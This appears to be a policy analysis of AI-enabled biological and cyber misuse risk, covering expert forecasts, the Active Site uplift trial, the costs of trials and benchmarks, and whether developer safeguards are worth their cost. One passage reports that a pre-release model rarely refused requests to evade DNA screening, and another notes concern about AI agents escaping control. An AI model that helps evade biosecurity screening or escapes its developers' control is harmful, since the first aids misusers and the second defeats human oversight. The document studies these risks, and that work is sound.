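A small change in procedure would separate the effect of seeing the trial's results from the effect of seeing the other forecasts. Researchers could show respondents the results, record their new forecasts, then show them the other forecasts and ask again. Only the first revision would measure what respondents had learned from the trial. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to see the results, the other forecasts, both or neither, but with 65 people, each group would have about 16.

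The forecasts for a repeat trial show that respondents can agree closely about a result that is still uncertain. For 2026, the middle half of the respondents put the AI group's success rate between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone would produce a much wider spread of results. If the true success rate were 7%, between two and nine people would typically succeed, or 3% to 12%. The respondents may well have known this, since the narrow range shows only how much their best guesses differed. An analyst who treated that range as their uncertainty about the result would be far too confident.

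The review of Righetti's model raises a similar problem. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters read his report and then gave their own estimates. The table compares the estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Quantity | Righetti | Median reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
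| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The estimates are close, but the reviewers had seen his numbers before giving theirs. People tend to stay near a figure they have just read, so the agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would have been. The reviewers' intervals are medians of the individual lower and upper bounds, so they show how uncertain a typical reviewer was but leave out most of the disagreement between reviewers.

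The remaining difference still matters for deciding whether Righetti's AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes $100 billion in damage. Righetti notes that it would. The difference between the reviewers' medians is 6,000 deaths a year, half of his figure. At the value he uses for a life, that is about $53 billion, which would fall below the threshold. The intervals are too wide to determine from either figure whether the scenario reaches it.

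### Experts on cybercrime, human and simulated

In cybercrime, researchers can check more of the inputs against records, but they have to ask experts how those inputs change as AI improves. Murray and colleagues based their questions on five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that an AI system has to find, exploit or repair. For each chosen task, an expert estimated what the risk model's inputs would be if attackers had AI that could solve it.

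Collecting expert estimates takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small businesses has ten factors and five difficulty levels, which makes 50 sets of estimates and reasons per expert in each of two rounds. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. People who agree to that much work may differ from those who refuse, and with nine participants, one unusual view affects the results considerably.

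The experts agreed much more about probabilities of success than about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Their disagreement about quantities also increased with the difficulty of the task. They may have disagreed more about quantities partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. But testing AI systems also provides the least evidence about the number of attackers, because tests on puzzles or software flaws do not measure how many criminals would take up ransomware if it became easier.

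The researchers also checked whether experts far from the group average gave wider ranges, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently gave narrow ranges around unusual answers, which does not make them wrong, since the whole group could be mistaken. Experts also made plain mistakes. One gave a value only a third of the baseline they had been shown, and another gave the same estimate for every task on a factor, regardless of difficulty.

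The nine human experts worked on only one of the study's nine models, the ransomware model. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts, which were copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different kinds of specialist. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare the two groups. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

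Multiplying estimates makes such gaps much larger. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 50% lower, the total is eight times lower. If each is 70% lower, the total is about 37 times lower. In the comparison, some human estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated ones, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The two groups' probability estimates matched closely, but that is reassuring only if the humans were right, and the simulated experts may have learned from the same published material as the humans.

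The simulated experts also agreed more with each other than the humans did, but that may only be because five versions of one AI system are less diverse than nine people. On some factors, the simulated experts estimated less uplift from AI that could solve a harder task than from AI that could solve an easier one. That makes no sense, because the question assumed that AI able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier ones.

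Two of the nine models even have lower total risk with the best AI of late 2025 than with none. One covers espionage by leading states and the other covers ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found another cause in the shape of the ranges. Their formula for the mean of a quantity is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

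Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $100,000, with a range from $10,000 to $1 million. The mean is $235,000. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to $120,000 but narrows the range to between $80,000 and $160,000, the mean falls by about half, to $120,000, even though the expert predicted more damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

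Asking experts about each factor has a clear advantage over asking for the total, because it shows where they disagree. But experts may agree on every factor and still reject the total obtained by multiplying them, for example because they expect companies to improve their defences once losses rise. Asking for the total as well would reveal this, and a large gap between the experts' total and the calculated one would be a reason to re-examine the model.

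### Forecasts that events can hardly test

The most cited survey on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), is now more than 20 years old. Lugar, an American senator who campaigned against the spread of such weapons, sent questions to 132 people whose opinions he valued, and 85 security experts answered. Their average estimate of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack was 19.7% within five years and 32.6% within ten. A minority gave very high answers, which raised these averages above the medians of 10% and 20%.

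Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that most documents citing the survey ignore this warning. Lugar had asked about a nuclear explosion "somewhere in the world", but one of these documents, a 2005 paper, presents his 29.2% average as the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States (quoted in the list of citations in Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2024).

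The survey's best-known figures put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten. Righetti repeats the 50% as the experts' estimate, but Lugar never asked them for a combined risk. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce either number. Both probably come from combining the medians for the four kinds of attack, which would give 48% over five years and 67% over ten if the risks were independent. Lugar writes that this calculation is invalid because they are not.

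The questions had weaknesses that a modern survey would avoid. Lugar asked about attacks with "numerous fatalities" but did not say how many. Booker and colleagues count no qualifying attack since 2005, but the Maryland database records a surge of attacks by al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and someone with a low threshold might count one of them as a major chemical attack. Lugar also asked for single numbers without ranges. Of the answers about the risk of attack, 12% fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring band. Many of the people who answered in the 50% to 59% band probably meant that they had no idea.

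Booker and colleagues conclude that the experts predicted poorly, partly because so few gave answers at or near zero. This is too harsh on most of them. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance is not wrong when it fails to happen. If the chance of a major biological attack had really been 10% in every five-year period, there would still have been a 66% chance of 20 years without one. At the experts' average estimate of 19.7%, that chance would have been 42%. Only the most confident respondents, such as the four who put the ten-year risk at 97% or more, can be said to have predicted poorly.

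Forecasts about AI are just as hard to score, because a decade without a rare event is only weak evidence about its probability. Ten years without an epidemic would raise the odds that a forecast of 0.3% a year is right, rather than one of 1.5%, by only 13%.

Researchers can score the same people on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute selected the 15 respondents who scored best on 12 questions whose answers were known after the trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for the whole group. Weighting by accuracy would therefore have lowered the estimate by no more than half. It is unknown whether this would have made the estimate more accurate, because skill at predicting how novices perform in a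 laboratory may not carry over to predicting what terrorists do.

### What more experts would add

If experts made independent errors, an average over many of them would soon become very accurate. But experts read the same papers and know the same cases. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, then n experts are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

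If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 46 experts provide about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more experts cannot raise that above two. At a correlation of 0.2, the 46 are equivalent to 4.6 independent experts. Adding people with different sources of evidence therefore improves a survey more than adding people with the same sources.

The institute's charts for the 2025 survey give a 95% confidence interval for the median expert's answer. The interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, and it shrinks as the sample grows. It does not measure uncertainty about the risk itself, which would be just as great if 4,600 experts had answered.

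An expert's answer is informative about a parameter only if it would probably have been different had the true value been different. Staff at a DNA supplier are worth asking what suspicious buyers do after a refusal, because they have seen it happen and some of them would know if refused buyers usually tried elsewhere. An investigator who has worked on foiled plots may also know how long suspects persisted before anyone noticed them. People who train novices in laboratories could give useful estimates too, although the virologists' forecasts are a reason to check those estimates against a small trial.

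Most experts have no evidence that distinguishes a high global intent rate from a low one, because so few attempts become public. If the true rate were ten times lower, a biologist or a superforecaster would have read the same newspapers and database entries, and would give much the same answer. A survey can then document the range of reasonable opinion, which a modeller needs for the simulation. Asking more people the same question will not narrow that range. If a discussion round does narrow it, the modeller should find out what new evidence came up before using the smaller interval.

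## Choosing studies and deciding without the missing numbers

If asking more experts will not narrow a number, a decision-maker can pay for a different kind of study or look for a choice that does not depend on the number. Studies of misuse differ in what they cost, how long they take and how soon their results go out of date.

### Cost, delay and shelf life

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. In his post for METR, Righetti compares that price with the cost of two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for AI. He puts the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, at $2.9 million.

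A company can rerun a benchmark on every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants. But companies have mainly used biology benchmarks to show that their models were worse than experts, which a benchmark can no longer do once AI overtakes the experts, often within months. If a $0.4 million benchmark is useful for six months, a year of such evidence costs $0.8 million. Righetti therefore considers the yearly costs of trials and benchmarks comparable. He adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so including another model is easy. That is true if participants can use several models, but comparing models requires separate groups, and the trial was already too small to detect a doubling reliably.

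Righetti thinks people who can organise trials are scarcer than the money to fund them. A trial that costs $1.9 million pays for itself if it has one chance in 1,000 of preventing a $2 billion mistake. Britain is giving its new AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, which would pay for more than 50 such trials.

Delay is harder to overcome, because companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Some safeguard tests fit into that time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that began on October 26 and produced its first findings four days later. With the separate safety classifiers off, an early version of the OpenAI model rarely refused requests for help in evading DNA screening. In response, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all, and it released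 the model on November 17. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a backup to the classifiers. The test could not show how many misusers the change would stop.

Safeguard results can go out of date even if nobody releases a new model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of models from ten developers on the same biology questions. Most models barely changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. An analyst who used the October figure in December would have overstated how many harmless questions that model's safeguards blocked.

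Some results from a study can also stay useful longer than others. In the Active Site trial, a new model makes the AI group's result less relevant, but the internet group's success rate does not depend on any AI model, so it should stay useful for years.

### Trials every six months

Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to test the models released in between. The trials would show whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do in a laboratory. If evidence were needed constantly, researchers could keep one trial open and recruit new participants as new models came out.

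At Active Site's cost, two trials a year would come to $3.8 million, and the results would still lag behind the newest models. If researchers choose the models at the start and need six months to get results, the latest results will always be for models that are six to 12 months old. Four frontier models came out during Active Site's eight weeks in the laboratory. At that rate, about 13 would come out in the six months from one trial to the next.

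The proposal therefore depends on how well benchmarks can fill the gap, and the evidence so far is discouraging. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, yet the Active Site trial found no gain for novices on the core tasks combined. Two years of half-yearly trials would add only four more comparisons between benchmark scores and laboratory results, each with a wide margin of error. Those comparisons might reveal a large change in how much AI helps novices, but they would not be enough to convert scores into uplift precisely. The benchmarks would also have to be hard enough that the newest models did not all score near the maximum.

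Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can largely reverse. If a trial finds that a closed model gives too much help, the developer can tighten its safeguards, so a few months at higher risk may be tolerable. He also excludes cases in which the risk between trials is too great or the next trial is too far off.

His own model gives a rough idea of what "tolerable" means. Six months at the higher risk in his AI scenario would add about 0.45 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic, or 6,000 expected deaths. An open-weight model that gave the same help would add about 4.4 points over five years, and nobody could withdraw it. Many specialised biology tools raise the same problem. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that most are open-source and lack safeguards.

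Even a closed model's release is only partly reversible. Tighter safeguards would cut off someone who needs repeated help with failed experiments, but a misuser who already has a complete plan can keep it. Open-weight models also tend to match closed ones after four to eight months, by AISI's estimate. A trial that starts when a closed model comes out may therefore produce results at about the time an equally capable open-weight model becomes available. The results could still be useful if open-weight developers waited for them before releasing their models.

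### When the unknown numbers cancel

Some decisions depend on how much AI changes the risk, and not on how large the risk is. For one group of people in Righetti's model, if AI affects only laboratory success:

risk with AI ÷ risk without AI = (A × L₁ × O × R × E × D) ÷ (A × L₀ × O × R × E × D) = L₁ ÷ L₀

L₀ and L₁ are the rates of laboratory success without and with AI. The other letters stand for actors, operational success, the intent rate, escalation and deaths, which all cancel because they are the same in the numerator and denominator. If AI raises laboratory success among STEM graduates from 1% to 11%, this group's risk rises elevenfold, whether its intent rate is 0.03 per million or a thousandth of that.

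The gain in precision can be very large. Righetti's intervals imply a 675-fold range for the annual risk from STEM graduates. The range for AI's multiplying effect was about 11.5-fold, including both the statistical error in the Active Site trial and a generous allowance for differences between participants and attackers.

The combined increase for several groups is the average of their individual increases, weighted by each group's share of the baseline risk. The table applies this to Righetti's scenario but leaves out his assumption about higher intent.

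| Group | Share of baseline risk | Increase in laboratory success | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 70% | 2 times | 1.4 |
| STEM bachelors | 23% | 11 times | 2.5 |
| Everybody else | 8% | 10 times | 0.8 |
| All groups | | | 4.7 times |

An error that affects every group's intent rate equally would leave the total at 4.7, but an error in only one group's rate would change it. For example, if the rate for biologists were ten times lower and the others were right, total risk would rise about ninefold, because the groups that gain most from AI would make up more of the baseline.

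The method also fails if AI changes more than laboratory success. Righetti assumes that the intent rate doubles in the two less qualified groups, which raises the total from 4.7 to 7.9. If the rate rose fivefold, the total would be about 18. In his scenario where AI also helps find a more dangerous virus, escalation and deaths change too, so only the number of actors and operational success still cancel.

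A company could use the ratio to keep a promise not to more than double the risk, or to compare two versions of a model. The ratio cannot show how much is worth spending on a safeguard, because that also depends on how large the risk was to begin with. A 7.9-fold increase would turn a risk of one epidemic in 600 years into one in about 75, adding roughly $100 billion a year in harm. With the much lower intent rate in Righetti's appendix, the same increase would turn one in 17,000 years into one in about 2,200, adding only about $3 billion a year.

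### How wrong the estimate can be

Break-even analysis asks how far an estimate would have to be from the truth before a different choice became better. For a safeguard that removes a fixed share of the added harm:

largest tolerable overestimate = (share removed × estimated harm) ÷ cost

The table applies this to safeguards that remove half of the $100 billion a year in Righetti's scenario. The last two columns are new calculations that treat his interval of $10 billion to $1 trillion as a lognormal distribution.

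| Annual cost | The safeguard pays unless the estimate is too high by more than | Chance that it does not pay | Value of knowing the harm exactly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50 times | 0.3% | $0.8 million |
| $5 billion | 10 times | 5% | $95 million |
| $20 billion | 2.5 times | 26% | $2.5 billion |
| $50 billion | no margin | 50% | $14 billion |

All four safeguards are worth buying for someone who cares only about the average outcome, because the average of this lognormal curve is about $266 billion, well above its median. The value of better information rises steeply with the safeguard's price. At a price of $1 billion, even perfect knowledge of the harm would be worth less per year than the cost of the Active Site trial, because it would almost never change the decision. If Righetti's interval is too narrow, as the conflicting intent rates in his report suggest, the figures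 in the last column are too low.

**At $1 billion a year**, more research on intent or deaths has little value once AI reaches the level in Righetti's scenario. Researchers should instead compare safeguards to find which prevents the most harm per dollar.

But uplift trials are still needed to show whether AI has reached that level. The pooled estimate for one task in the Active Site trial was a multiplier of 1.42. If AI multiplied laboratory success by that much in every group and changed nothing else, the added harm would be about $6 billion a year, and a safeguard that removed half of it would be worth $1 billion. If AI helped only STEM graduates, the added harm would be about $1.4 billion, and the safeguard would cost more than it saved.

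If the safeguard costs $20 billion a year, several unknowns could reverse the decision, alone or together. If AI raised laboratory success among STEM graduates to 5% instead of 11%, the added harm would fall to about $60 billion, and removing half of it would still justify the cost. The same holds if AI left the intent rate unchanged, which would put the added harm at about $53 billion. If both were true, the added harm would be only $33 billion, and removing half would no longer cover the cost. A funder might therefore need both an uplift trial and evidence on how intent responds to easier methods.

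A review of secret files on foiled plots would also help, but with a ninefold interval, the estimated intent rate could still be off by about threefold in either direction. Research on how many misusers switch to another model could reverse the decision by itself. If the safeguard stops 95% of misusers but nine in ten of those stopped find an equally helpful alternative, it removes only $9.5 billion of harm, which would justify a cost of $1 billion but not $20 billion.

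**At $50 billion a year**, Righetti's central estimate is exactly at the break-even point, so almost any unknown in the model could change the answer. One of these unknowns is the frequency of epidemics worse than any on record, which no feasible study can establish.

The answer also depends on the value of a life, which is partly a moral question. Righetti uses the American figure, although most of the deaths would probably occur in other countries. At $1 million per life, the added harm would be $12 billion a year, and the $20 billion safeguard would not be worth its cost. But he leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage, and including them would increase the estimated harm.

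### What developers did before the evidence was in

AI companies have repeatedly added safeguards without knowing whether their models crossed a danger threshold. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of uplift that calls for its stricter "ASL-3" protections, and released the model with them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In July 2025, OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

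The results of the Active Site trial, which included Claude Opus 4, came out only in 2026. They suggest that novices gained less than the companies had feared. They don't show that the companies were wrong to act, because neither could have known the result and the trial did not include trained biologists.

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports the same judgement in September, again "with some uncertainty".

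On September 22, Anthropic reached the same finding for Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model places it at CB-1 but not CB-2, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards developed for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. It had reached the same finding on both thresholds for the earlier Claude Opus 5 but applied only its ASL-3 protections, so the category alone did not determine the safeguards. The difference probably reflects capability, since Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many tests.

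The thresholds can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, so the findings from June and September may use different definitions.

OpenAI has accepted slower releases in order to get stronger evidence. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra and introduced safety cases. The company's main concern there is AI agents that escape control, not people who misuse AI for biology. The policy still reverses the usual burden of proof, because the company must show that a model is safe enough before moving it to the next stage.

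### Acting early or waiting

The main argument for precaution is that evidence may arrive too late. In Righetti's scenario, each six-month delay in adopting a safeguard that removes half of the added risk adds about 3,000 expected deaths. Because safeguards also take months to build, Righetti's post for METR separates the decision to start developing a safeguard from the decision to rely on it. Companies that build safeguards early can find weaknesses and reduce false alarms before a trial shows an urgent need.

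People who favor waiting can point to how little evidence there is of actual attacks. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet bioterrorism remains extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the publication that having the skills does not mean wanting to use them. This is a good argument against assuming that every capable person is dangerous, but it does not contradict Righetti's model, because his intent rate implies that the world's 150,000 biologists would make only one serious attempt every 22 years.

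The stronger argument for waiting is that safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and an older model answered them instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Safeguards can also lead to deaths by blocking research. Suppose a new treatment would save 100,000 people a year. If safeguards delayed it by one month, about 8,300 people would die who could have been saved. By comparison, a safeguard that halved the added risk in Righetti's scenario would prevent 6,000 expected deaths a year. Nobody has measured how much research AI safeguards delay, so the model lacks this number too. A company could start to measure it by giving randomly chosen scientists broader access and comparing their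 progress with that of scientists who keep the standard version.

Broad safeguards can also give other users access sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August, the company introduced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. It did so because the new classifier was better at recognising harmless questions, not because new evidence had lowered the company's estimate of the risk. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for much of their work.

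Companies can reduce this burden by giving verified researchers broader access. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biology work is impeded can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. But verification must do more than confirm a person's degree, because qualifications do not prove good intentions. On Righetti's baseline figures, the average person with a biology doctorate is about 400 times as likely to cause an epidemic as the average STEM graduate, though the risk is still below one in 100 million a year. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers evaluate these access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases.

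Righetti favours targeted measures and compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. Some of these measures do not depend on any one AI model. For example, the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a news round-up by Homeland Security Newswire. Such rules can stop a misuser who has switched to an open-weight model, and they leave scientists free to ask an AI system questions.

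If a safeguard is easy to remove, a company can use it while a study runs. Six months of the $20 billion safeguard would cost $10 billion and prevent about $25 billion of harm on Righetti's central estimate. If the study then found little uplift, the company could drop the safeguard. This works only if the company would really drop it, and temporary restrictions can easily become permanent. Righetti advises companies to decide in advance which trial results would require stronger safeguards. They could also state which results would allow weaker ones.
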